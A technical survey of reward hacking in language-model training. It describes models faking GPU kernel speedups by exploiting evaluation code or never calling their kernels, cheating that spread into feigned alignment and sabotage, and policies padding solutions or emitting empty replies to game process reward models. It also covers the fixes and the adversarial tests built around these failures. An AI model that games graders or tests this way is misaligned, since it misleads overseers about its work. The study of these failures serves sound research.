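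Selecting programs by measured speed can produce fakes even when no training takes place. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which used existing language models to write kernels, kept the fastest and asked for variations on them. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports that outside testers could not confirm the figures, and that the company then apologized. Its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it skip the correctness check. The company's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), describes a similar search on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times without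 the tasks that had known loopholes. Some of the fakes had appeared to run 50 to 120 times as fast.

Other cheats earn the credit for a correct answer without making the code faster. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) notes that a copy of the PyTorch reference passes the correctness check and runs at about the reference speed, so a model can earn reward without learning to write kernels. If the grader requires a new kernel, the model can write one and not use it. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists kernels that the program never called, kernels whose results it did not use, and kernels that returned their input unchanged. The stronger model in *Kevin* wrote kernels only for trivial operations and left the computationally heavy ones to PyTorch. Its developers responded by giving zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made functions.

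Hardware limits offer a way to catch the most extreme fakes. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives the example of multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns on Nvidia's H100 chip. The task takes about 137 billion operations and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion per second, so no real program can finish in less than about 0.138 milliseconds. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) builds such a limit into its score:

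S = 1 / (1 + (T − T_limit) / (T_base − T_limit))

Here T is the program's running time, T_base is the time of an already optimized program, and T_limit is the shortest time the hardware allows. A program that matches the optimized one scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Anything faster triggers an inspection. The score therefore has a ceiling, as the pass rate does, but a program that fakes a believable speed can still avoid inspection.

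For that reason, the benchmark also tries to block particular tricks. It runs the correctness check several times on random inputs, and moves data to new memory addresses before each timed run so that a program can't recognize an old input by its address. Zeng and colleagues now change the inputs on every timed call, because a program that stored its outputs for repeated inputs had appeared to make an encryption function 194 times as fast, compared with 38 times for their reference solution.

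Longer optimization seems to make the problem worse. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) let agents repeatedly revise programs against public evaluations, then measured the results on a held-out set. On KernelBench, 73.8% of the optimizations improved the public score without improving the held-out one, as did 46.8% on an algorithm design benchmark. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. These figures count every gain that failed to carry over, so some of the programs may have overfit the public evaluations without exploiting a loophole.

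### What cheating teaches beyond the task

A model that learns to cheat in one setting may also cheat in others. Khalifa and colleagues tested their Countdown models on ordinary programming problems, with some tests visible and others hidden. An AI monitor checked for programs that copied answers from the visible tests or returned fixed values to satisfy them. Models that had learned to cheat on the number puzzles also cheated on the programming problems, although their reinforcement learning had included no such problems.

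In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that learning to cheat on coding tasks can lead to misbehaviour well beyond programming. They gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat, through prompts or additional training texts, and then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to feign agreement with its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and, when working as a coding agent, attempt sabotage. Safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

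When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow. That misbehaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on how the model interpreted cheating. Because the researchers had given the model information about how to cheat, the experiment does not show how often ordinary training would lead to the same result.

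## Adding up step scores from a learned grader

Rewarding the steps of a mathematical solution usually requires a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step. Like any learned grader, a PRM makes mistakes, but an early failure came from adding up its scores, which let models earn more reward by padding their solutions with unnecessary steps.

### What the step labels mean

Lightman and colleagues had people label the solution steps used to train their PRM. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Annotators marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, and neutral if the case was unclear, as with a valid step that is a poor idea. The researchers used the labels only up to the first mistake, so for a wrong solution the PRM was trained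 on the acceptable steps and then one bad one.

Because this labour is expensive, the team selected incorrect solutions for labelling that the current PRM rated highly. Each necessarily contained at least one step the PRM had misjudged. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with sampling. To label a step, a language model called the completer finishes the solution N times from that point, and a program checks the answers. The label can be hard or soft:

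hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / N

The researchers used eight continuations per step and trained their PRM on hard labels, which were easier to fit into ordinary language-model training. A hard label counts a step as good if at least one continuation succeeds, which is lenient. If the completer succeeds only 10% of the time from a given step, at least one of eight attempts will succeed 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸).

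Human and automatic labels for the same step can disagree, because a human label records whether the step is correct, while an automatic label records whether the completer can still reach the answer after it.

| Step | Human label | Automatic label |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but the completer sometimes recovers | Negative | Hard: usually 1; soft: above 0 |
| Correct, but the problem is too hard for the completer | Positive | 0 |
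| Correct but pointless, such as restating the question | Positive or neutral | About the same as for the step before |

The last row matters most for reinforcement learning. Neither kind of label measures how much a step contributes, so a PRM can give filler steps a high score and still be correct by the standard it was trained on.

### From ranking solutions to rewarding them

Both teams used their PRMs to pick the best of many finished solutions, so they had to turn each solution's step scores into a single score. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to estimate the probability that every step was correct, and the solutions they picked this way had the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. The *Math-Shepherd* team used the lowest step score. Standard reinforcement learning adds up the rewards in an episode. Solution length affects the results of these three methods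 very differently.

| Method | 5 steps at 0.9 | 50 steps at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.59 | 0.005 |
| Lowest score | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 4.5 | 45 |

With soft labels, the sum also has no sensible meaning. A score of 0.9 then means an estimated 90% chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Fifty steps that each score 0.9 add up to 45, even though the solution can reach the answer only once.

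The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that adds up the logarithm of each step's probability of being correct. This is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so five steps at 0.9 total −0.53 and fifty total −5.3. No step can add more than zero, which removes the incentive to pad. But the reward creates an incentive to leave steps out, because even a necessary step usually lowers the total.

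*Math-Shepherd* also tested reinforcement learning, using PPO with a reward at the end of each step. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when a learned grader scored only the whole solution. The comparison did not include a plain binary reward. The experiments also limited sequences to 512 tokens, which may have left the policy little room to pad its solutions.

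### Solutions full of one-word steps

Gao and colleagues made the missing comparison in October 2024. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics questions and tested it on MATH. They trained their PRM on hard labels based on eight continuations, as in *Math-Shepherd*. A correct answer earned 5 and each step earned its PRM score, so six extra steps scoring 0.9 each added 5.4, more than the reward for a correct answer.

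| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% |
| Binary | 30.58% |
| Binary plus a learned score for the whole solution | 30.57% |
| Binary plus step scores | 11.16% |
| Binary plus normalized step scores | 29.66%, later 12.36% |
| Binary plus step scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Binary plus step scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Binary plus step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

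Adding the raw step scores left the model less than half as accurate as before training. The 11.16% comes from the end of the first of five passes through the training questions, which the researchers reported because accuracy fell in later passes. Normalizing the scores only delayed the decline. The learned score for the whole solution neither helped nor hurt when added to a binary reward that already checked the answer exactly.

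For example, the trained policy was asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Establish formula" and "Solve", without giving a pattern or a formula, and the PRM scored them between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps contained only an emoji or a word such as "ready" or "nothing", and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total reward was 146.42. Since no step can score above 1, the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

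The PRM scored the early steps too high but the later ones low. The later steps still raised the total because even a score of 0.12 adds to it. A better PRM would therefore slow this kind of padding without removing the incentive, unless it gave useless steps exactly zero.

Two simple corrections, penalizing each step and averaging the step scores, also failed. Gao and colleagues padded a correct solution with nonsense steps, copies of a middle step or copies of the last sentence. With the per-step penalty, all three kinds of padding could still score higher than the original. With averaging, copies of the last sentence still raised the score. For example, if the steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.95, their average is 0.84, and repeating the last step six more times raises it to about 0.91.

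### Clip and Delta

Write s_k for the PRM's score for step k of a solution with K steps. The first of Gao and colleagues' repairs, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything above zero:

r_k = min(s_k − η, 0)

With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 receives a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.2 receives −0.6. No step can add reward, so padding at best leaves the total unchanged. The words "ready" and "nothing" would each have reduced the policy's reward by almost 0.7.

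The second repair, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

r_k = s_k − s_(k+1) for every step before the second-to-last
r_(K−1) = s_(K−1) for the second-to-last step
r_K = 0 for the last step

The last step gets no PRM reward because the binary reward already judges it. When the trainer adds up the rewards, the scores in the middle cancel. With α as the weight of the PRM,

return from step k onwards = α × s_k + binary reward

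for every step except the last, whose return is just the binary reward. For the whole solution, the PRM contributes only α × s_1, however many steps follow.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite direction. Shaping adds a bonus that cancels out over an episode, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. If the potential is the PRM's latest score, shaping gives step k the new score minus the old one, s_k − s_(k−1), whereas Delta gives it s_k − s_(k+1). The table compares the two on a solution whose third step contains a mistake, with the potential set to zero at the start and the end.

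| Step | PRM score | Delta reward | Delta, from this step on | Shaping bonus | Shaping, from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

In training, a step's credit is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Under shaping, the bonus from step 3 onwards depends only on the score before step 3, so it is −0.9 whatever step 3 contains. Only the final result can make one version of step 3 better than another. Under Delta, step 3 keeps its own score and the deduction that matches it falls on step 2, so the PRM still affects which step the policy learns to write.

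This makes Delta more informative than shaping, but it also removes the guarantee. Suppose the policy can write either a calculation that scores 0.7 and leads to the right answer half the time, or a vague remark that scores 0.95 and leads to the right answer 48% of the time. With Gao and colleagues' weights, the calculation has an expected reward of 0.7 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.2 and the remark 0.95 + 5 × 0.48 = 3.35. Delta therefore favours the remark, whereas shaping would favour the calculation. Delta limits how much a policy can gain by raising its PRM score, but it doesn't eliminate that gain.

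In practice, the limit was enough to stabilize training. When the model always chose the most likely next token, Clip and Delta together gave the best result, 31.44%, which is 0.86 percentage points above the binary reward alone. On five other models, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.42 points to a gain of 0.68. When the models sampled their answers at random, as they do in training, the combination beat the binary reward on all six by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

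The chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed, with differences between −0.2 and +0.4 points. The repaired step scores seem to have made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, without helping them solve many new ones. Better exploration was one of the main reasons for wanting step rewards, so this is a modest gain for the work of training and running a second model.

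### Using the lowest score instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argued that the sum itself was the problem. People who rank finished solutions with a PRM often use the lowest step score, so the researchers trained the policy to raise that score. They called their method PURE. If step w has the lowest score in the solution, the return from step t is

G_t = s_w if t is at or before w
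G_t = 0 if t comes after w

Steps before the lowest-scoring one share its score because they led to it, and later steps get nothing because they cannot change the minimum. The return now stays within the range of a single score instead of growing with the number of steps.

To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues transformed the scores so that their ordinary sum would be close to the minimum:

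r_i = s_i × e^(−s_i/T) / (e^(−s_1/T) + … + e^(−s_n/T))

This is a softmax weighting that gives low scores more weight. As the temperature T approaches zero, the lowest-scoring step gets all the weight. The researchers used T = 0.1, which has the following effect on a four-step solution.

| Step | PRM score | Transformed reward | Return from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.000 | 0.10 |
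| 2 | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.004 | 0.00 |

The team trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem and a version of RLOO. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed step scores collapsed by training step 25. By training step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Adding a binary reward on some of the problems did not prevent the collapse. Training stayed stable for more than 200 steps when the lowest step score was used instead of the sum.

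PURE also reached the same accuracy on 500 MATH problems as training with a binary reward, in about 30% of the steps. The overall saving is smaller, because a seven-billion-parameter PRM had to score every rollout, and that PRM depended on PRM800K's human labels.

When the PRM was the only reward, the improvement did not last. At step 270, the PRM reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually failed this way. The researchers could see the failure because they also recorded whether answers were correct, without using this for training, but someone without the true answers would have seen only the reward rising.

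### Plans, giant steps and empty replies

Cheng and colleagues found three kinds of reward hacking, each with a different cause. In the first, the model planned a solution but never carried it out. Asked to calculate 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, it listed seven stages, such as rewriting the terms as tangents, and ended by describing how to add the results, without giving a number. The PRM tended to score planning steps higher than calculations, and summing the scores widened the difference. In one rollout with three planning steps and six solution steps, the summed scores made the planning more likely and the faulty calculations less likely, so training pushed the model towards planning alone. Using the lowest step score instead of the sum made all nine steps less likely, especially the first mistake.

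The second failure was that the model wrote a solution as one enormous step. The baseline for the advantages caused this, because it at first subtracted the average reward per step from every step. Suppose every solution in a group has a total transformed reward of 0.6, and the solutions other than the one being scored average six steps, or 0.1 per step. After the subtraction, a six-step solution totals 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, a twelve-step solution totals 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and a one-step solution totals 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

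The training code treated a blank line as the end of a step, so the model stopped leaving blank lines. In one such solution, it had to find the median to the base of a triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. It misplaced the corners and answered √545 instead of 30. Because the whole solution was a single step, the PRM could not score the misplaced corners separately from the rest. The researchers corrected the incentive by spreading the baseline over a fixed number of tokens, so the number of steps no longer affected it.

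In the third failure, the model replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the question and the text so far, so the score can't account for whether a solution follows, and a polite phrase contains no mathematical error. This was the most common failure when the PRM was the only reward, and Cheng and colleagues considered it unavoidable with a PRM that scores this way.

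The lowest-score rule probably encouraged the third failure. Adding a step can lower the minimum score but never raise it, so the safest solution has as few steps as possible. Summing positive scores favors solutions with more steps. Neither method rewards a policy for finishing the problem, so the reward must also depend on the final answer.

### True answers for a tenth of the problems

The fix was to add a binary reward, based on known answers, for about 800 of the 8,000 problems and use the process reward model (PRM) alone for the rest. Empty replies earn nothing on the problems with known answers, and the policy cannot distinguish these from the others. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

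| Starting model | Before training | Binary reward | PRM only | PRM plus answers for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

These scores are from the best checkpoint in each run, out of those saved every 50 steps. Picking the best one raises every score somewhat, and it especially helps the runs with only a PRM because it leaves out what happened after the hacking began.

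The 53.3% average also depends heavily on AMC23, a benchmark of 40 problems from an American school competition. The combined method scored 82.5% on it and the binary reward 60%, a difference of nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the combined method averaged 46.0% and the binary reward 45.3%. The results for the other two starting models are more convincing, because the combined method leads by about 3.5 points even without AMC23. Training with a PRM and a small supply of true answers therefore seems to work at least as well as training with true answers for every problem, which would be useful where answers are scarce.

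The combination can still fail if the PRM has too much weight. When the researchers doubled the PRM reward for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, some long and highly repetitive solutions reached the right answer, so the binary reward gave them full marks. The model then learned to repeat itself within five updates. Giving zero to repetitive solutions hardly helped, because the model began to repeat the same content in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

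### Other ways to combine scores

Cheng and colleagues hoped that a generative PRM, which writes out an assessment before giving its verdict, would recognize empty replies and endless repetition. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that policies trained with such a grader exploited both the grader and the way the trainer combined its verdicts. Some policies appended a different problem to their answer. The PRM then assessed that problem and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on the real task fell almost to zero.

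Other policies in the same experiments changed the number of steps. When the average step verdict made up 40% of the reward, policies split simple operations into many tiny steps. If three of four steps are correct, the average is 75%, but splitting each correct step into four raises it to 12 out of 13, or 92%, without fixing the mistake. Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps. A correct step in a ten-step solution then earned 0.1, while a one-step solution could earn 1, so policies put everything into a single step.

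Paying for the part of a wrong solution that comes before its first mistake creates another incentive to write more. *Cliff* (2026) analyses this case. Let A be the credit for each token of a correct solution, λ the fraction of it that goes to each token before a mistake, and b the baseline. Each of those tokens then has an advantage of

λA − b

If this is positive, a wrong solution can increase its total by delaying the mistake. With A = 1, b = 0.05 and λ = 0.2, every extra token adds 0.15. The paper calculates that a λ below 0.3 would keep the totals of correct solutions above those of wrong ones, because correct solutions in its experiments were about 30% of the maximum length. Removing the incentive to delay a mistake requires a much smaller λ, and the main experiments set λ to zero. The paper points out that a longer valid beginning can contain real progress, which the method is meant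 to reward, so the result depends on whether the judge can distinguish progress from padding.

Another option is to stop using step scores before the policy learns to exploit them. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tried this with an agent that edits videos over many turns. A judge scored each turn for behaviour such as inspecting the material and reflecting on the results. When the weight on these scores was fixed, the scores kept rising after update 30 while the reward for the finished task fell. The agent kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a result, much like the mathematical model that only made plans.

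Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. The agent also reasoned longer and reflected more often than with a fixed weight, so it kept those habits after the judge stopped rewarding them. But the researchers chose the schedule after seeing when the first run began to fail, and a new task would probably need a different one.

### Step scores in large training runs

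Several DeepSeek researchers contributed to *Math-Shepherd*, an early paper on PRMs, but by 2025 the company had decided against using PRMs to train its reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* lists them among its unsuccessful attempts, partly because general reasoning is hard to divide into clear steps. Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels are too slow to collect at scale. The paper adds that a PRM "inevitably leads" to reward hacking and that retraining it takes extra resources.

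The experiments with smaller models support parts of this verdict. Moving the blank lines was enough to defeat PURE's definition of a step, and every run that relied only on a PRM ended in reward hacking. But "inevitably" is too strong for rewards that also include the final answer, since training was stable at the usual settings both with Gao and colleagues' repaired scores and in PURE with some true answers. DeepSeek gives no figures for its own attempts and says its failures do not prove the approach unworkable. It still considers PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, where the policy is not learning to exploit them.

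The company did use learned graders for the helpfulness and safety of R1's answers, but it limited their use. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, it added preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them longer could lead to reward hacking.

Rewards for intermediate behaviour have since returned in at least one large training run. *Forge* (2026) describes how MiniMax, a Chinese developer, trained M2.5, a model for coding and other long tasks. A rollout could contain up to 200,000 tokens and thousands of actions, which made it hard to tell from the final result alone which actions had helped. MiniMax therefore used a composite reward that included process rewards for the quality of the output along the way and a reward for finishing tasks quickly.

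MiniMax attributes M2.5's performance to its training system, learning algorithm and composite reward together, so the contribution of the process rewards is unclear. These rewards may avoid one of DeepSeek's difficulties, because a grader can penalize poor output in the middle of a long task without deciding whether every reasoning step is correct.

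## What learned step graders respond to

A trainer can combine step scores so that padding doesn't raise the total reward, but the result still depends on whether the step scores are right. For example, when Cheng and colleagues' model learned to reply with a polite phrase, the PRM gave that phrase a high score. Such mistakes depend partly on the labels used to train the PRM.

### What the training labels teach

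Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, compared three sources of training labels for process reward models (PRMs) in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained one PRM on labels from sampled continuations (the *Math-Shepherd* method), one on a larger language model's labels for the same solutions, and one on the human labels in PRM800K. They tested all three on ProcessBench, which requires a grader to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions, so a grader that approves everything scores poorly.

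| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench score | Accuracy when picking the best of eight solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data. But it came last at picking solutions with right answers, which is how developers had usually evaluated PRMs. The differences in the last column are small, and a simple majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than any of the three PRMs.

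On olympiad problems, the PRM trained on sampled continuations marked only 41.3% of sound solutions as sound, compared with 87.3% for the PRM trained on human labels, probably because the model writing the continuations often failed on such problems even from correct steps. PRMs can also be too lenient when the final answer is right. Zhang and colleagues collected 521 ProcessBench solutions that had a right answer but a wrong step. Seven public PRMs from other developers detected the mistake in only 10% to 28% of them, averaged over four sets of problems. A policy trained with one of these graders could therefore get high step scores for faulty reasoning that step rewards are supposed to discourage.

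To fix this, the team kept only solutions where the continuations and the AI judge agreed on where the mistake was. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team then applied the filter to a larger dataset and released the resulting PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and found 53.9% of the mistakes in solutions with right answers. Later studies of how PRMs fail have often used this model because it was among the strongest available.

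Even this PRM accepted 69.3% of wrong steps on PRMBench, another collection of step-checking problems, while rejecting only 4.3% of correct ones (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026, *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*). The paper attributes this leniency partly to unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, only 14.2% of whole solutions are correct but 73.1% of steps are, because a wrong solution usually contains many good steps before its mistake. A grader that approved every step would therefore be right about 73.1% of them.

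That imbalance cannot directly explain why the Qwen PRM is lenient, because the Qwen team trained it on their own labels, although those may have been unbalanced too. Some graders are too strict instead. GenPRM-7B, which writes out its assessment, rejected 73.9% of the wrong steps but also nearly half of the correct ones.

### Changing the wording or the logic

A good grader should give the same score to a reworded solution and a lower one to a solution whose logic no longer holds. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Under Attack* by having GPT-4o edit thousands of ProcessBench solutions or the questions attached to them. They scored the original and edited versions with the Qwen PRM and with Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, a grader from the Chinese company Skywork. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success, so they used its score for the last step. Qwen's is meant to detect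 mistakes, so they used its lowest step score.

| Edit | Mean change, Qwen 7B | Mean change, Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording, lengthening, shortening or reordering within a step | −0.01 to −0.03 | −0.02 to −0.04 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Attaching an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Inserting an invented assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

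Changes in wording had little effect on either PRM's scores, but the two responded differently to flawed logic. The Qwen PRM usually lowered its score sharply for an invented assumption, although it missed many cases altogether, while the Skywork PRM's score barely changed on average. Part of this difference may come from what the two graders estimate. The paper's example adds the assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20 and leaves the rest of the solution unchanged. If the calculation doesn't use that assumption, the answer is still right, so a grader that predicts success should lower its score little, if at all. ProcessBench also includes solutions that were already wrong, and their scores may have been too low to fall much further.

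The results for unrelated questions are harder to interpret because the paper's text conflicts with its table of averages. According to the text, Skywork's PRM reliably detects the mismatch, with most changes near −0.8, while the Qwen PRM largely fails to. But in the table, the Qwen PRM has the larger average change.

An earlier study, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), also found that removing the question has little effect. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 16 solutions per problem, and a small Skywork PRM chose among them. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 64.4% without the PRM, 66.5% with it, and 66.1% when the PRM could not see the question. Removing the second half of each solution instead lowered accuracy to 64.6%, almost the same as without the PRM. The paper concludes that graders check whether a solution is consistent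 with itself and with the question, without really understanding how the reasoning solves the problem.

Another, milder explanation is that a grader can often work out the question from the solution, because a solution normally repeats the numbers it uses. Graders also use the question when they have one. In a second experiment with a weaker policy and a different PRM, using the PRM to choose among eight solutions raised accuracy from 24.8% to 33.0%. Accuracy was 31.1% when the PRM wasn't given the question and 23.2% when it was given the wrong one, which is worse than not using the PRM at all.

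Choosing among solutions to the same question is also an easy task for a grader that mostly checks consistency, because no candidate can gain by answering a different question. During training, a policy can raise its reward that way, as some policies in the *ScalePRM* experiments did by appending a different problem.

Adding whole steps affects scores much more than adding words within a step. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) edited 4,687 solutions without changing their answers and scored them with five PRMs. Adding redundant steps, such as restating an earlier result, raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than 10% for 47.6% of solutions. Reordering independent steps raised the scores of the *Math-Shepherd* PRM and a Skywork PRM by that much for about 30% of solutions. Adding phrases such as "clearly" had less effect but still raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than 10% for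 13.9% of solutions.

Tiwari and colleagues found no such effect when they made steps wordier, but they used the Qwen PRM's lowest score, whereas Shihab and colleagues analyse how extra steps affect an average score. The reordering result is also less certain than the others. When people checked a sample, 11.3% of the reordered solutions were no longer valid. The researchers removed the invalid ones they found, but people checked only 500 edited solutions in all.

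### Searching for wrong solutions that score higher

Edits that preserve the answer can raise a score for no good reason, but it is worse for training if the score rises when an edit makes the answer wrong. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) started with 107 correct solutions to school word problems and searched for edits that made the final answer wrong but raised the PRM's score. They sorted the edits into 25 categories (five kinds of edit at five sizes) and kept the most successful edit in each. This is meant to reveal a range of weaknesses, whereas an ordinary search might return many versions of the same one.

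When they averaged the Qwen PRM's step scores, the search found 44 successful edits, the largest of which raised the score by 0.294. When they used the lowest step score, it found only one. The edits worked by padding. If a solution's k steps average r, and m added steps average u, the average changes by

m / (k + m) × (u − r)

so any added step that scores above the average raises it. Suppose a correct solution has steps scoring 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8. An edit makes the last step wrong, which lowers its score to 0.4, and then adds six checking steps at 0.95 each. The average rises from 0.80 to 0.85, while the lowest score falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

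A control experiment confirmed that the padding did not have to be persuasive. The researchers changed the final number in every solution and also made one of five plain edits. All 47 successes came from the two edits that added empty filler or restated the goal. The three edits that only damaged the reasoning never raised the score.

The size of the weakness varies with the problem, the scoring rule and the PRM. Only 16.8% of the problems had any successful edit, and 3.7% had one that raised the score by more than 0.1. On harder competition problems, the lowest-score rule let through 19 successful edits, but the largest gain was no more than 0.020, compared with 0.232 when step scores were averaged. Hundreds of edits succeeded against another PRM, from the RLHFlow project, but the largest gain was 0.005, too small to matter much in practice.

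Tiwari and colleagues tried a stronger attack that requires full access to the grader. They used automatic optimization to find strings of up to 100 tokens that raised the scores of flawed solutions, then added those strings to flawed solutions of other problems. The average score on these other problems rose from 0.305 to 0.924 for Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, but only from 0.320 to 0.377 for its seven-billion-parameter version. For the Qwen PRM, it fell from 0.287 to 0.245. The search used only eight solutions and the test another eight, so the small changes may be noise, but the increase for the smallest grader is too large to dismiss.

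### Training a policy on the grader's scores

A policy in training doesn't have access to the grader's internals and rarely produces strings of odd tokens. To test whether it would find weaknesses anyway, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the 2024 AIME problems. The PRM's score was the only reward, and they recorded answer accuracy separately. The table compares the results with those of the token attack.

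| | Skywork PRM, 1.5B | Qwen PRM, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions to new problems, before and after adding the string | 0.305 → 0.924 | 0.287 → 0.245 |
| PRM reward in training | From about 0.1 to above 0.8 | 1.0 within 100 steps |
| Accuracy on the training problems | At most 3–4% | 0% |
| What the policy learned to write | Elaborate but wrong reasoning | One opening sentence |

The Qwen PRM, which had resisted the token attack, failed faster and more completely in training. The policy ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so a grader that checks for mistakes has nothing to penalize.

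Resistance to the token attack did not predict resistance to training because the attack could only add text to a flawed solution, while the policy being trained could change the solution itself. If the trainer uses the lowest step score, a flawed step keeps the score down unless the added text changes how the grader reads that step. The policy could avoid the low score by leaving out the flawed step, along with every other step. A developer who tested the Qwen PRM only by attaching text to bad solutions would have had no warning of this.

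The policy trained with the Skywork PRM still wrote full solutions, so the researchers tried to measure how much of its higher reward came from style. They took its solutions to the 2025 AIME problems, which it had not trained on, and had them reworded without changing the mathematics. If the reward came from the reasoning, the scores should have stayed the same. Training had raised the policy's average score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered their average to 0.472, which removed 0.169 of the gain, or 43%.

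The other 57% remained after the rewording, but much of it probably came from content that raised the score without solving the problem, since accuracy had stayed near zero. The 43% is also uncertain, because the comparison includes no reworded solutions from the untrained policy. If rewording lowers this PRM's scores in general, the policy did not learn all of the 0.169 in training. But rewording ordinary solutions had changed the larger Skywork PRM's score by only 0.02 on average. Style may have little effect on a grader's scores for ordinary solutions and still affect its scores for text from a policy trained to raise them. The two PRMs differ in size, so these results don't prove it.

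The choice of policy and problems also made failure likely. AIME problems are very hard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and with 30 problems, an accuracy of 3–4% is about one correct answer. Accuracy had almost no chance of rising, so any increase in reward was bound to look like a divergence. The results varied more than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports PRM rewards above 0.9 and accuracy below 4%, but the text gives a reward above 0.8 for the run with the Skywork PRM, and the run that reached 1.0 had an accuracy of zero.

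A fairer test would probably have delayed the failure without preventing it. That happened in Cheng and colleagues' PRM-only runs, which used mostly larger policies and easier problems. A weak policy trained on hard problems probably fails sooner because learning to get high scores from the grader is easier than learning to solve the problems.

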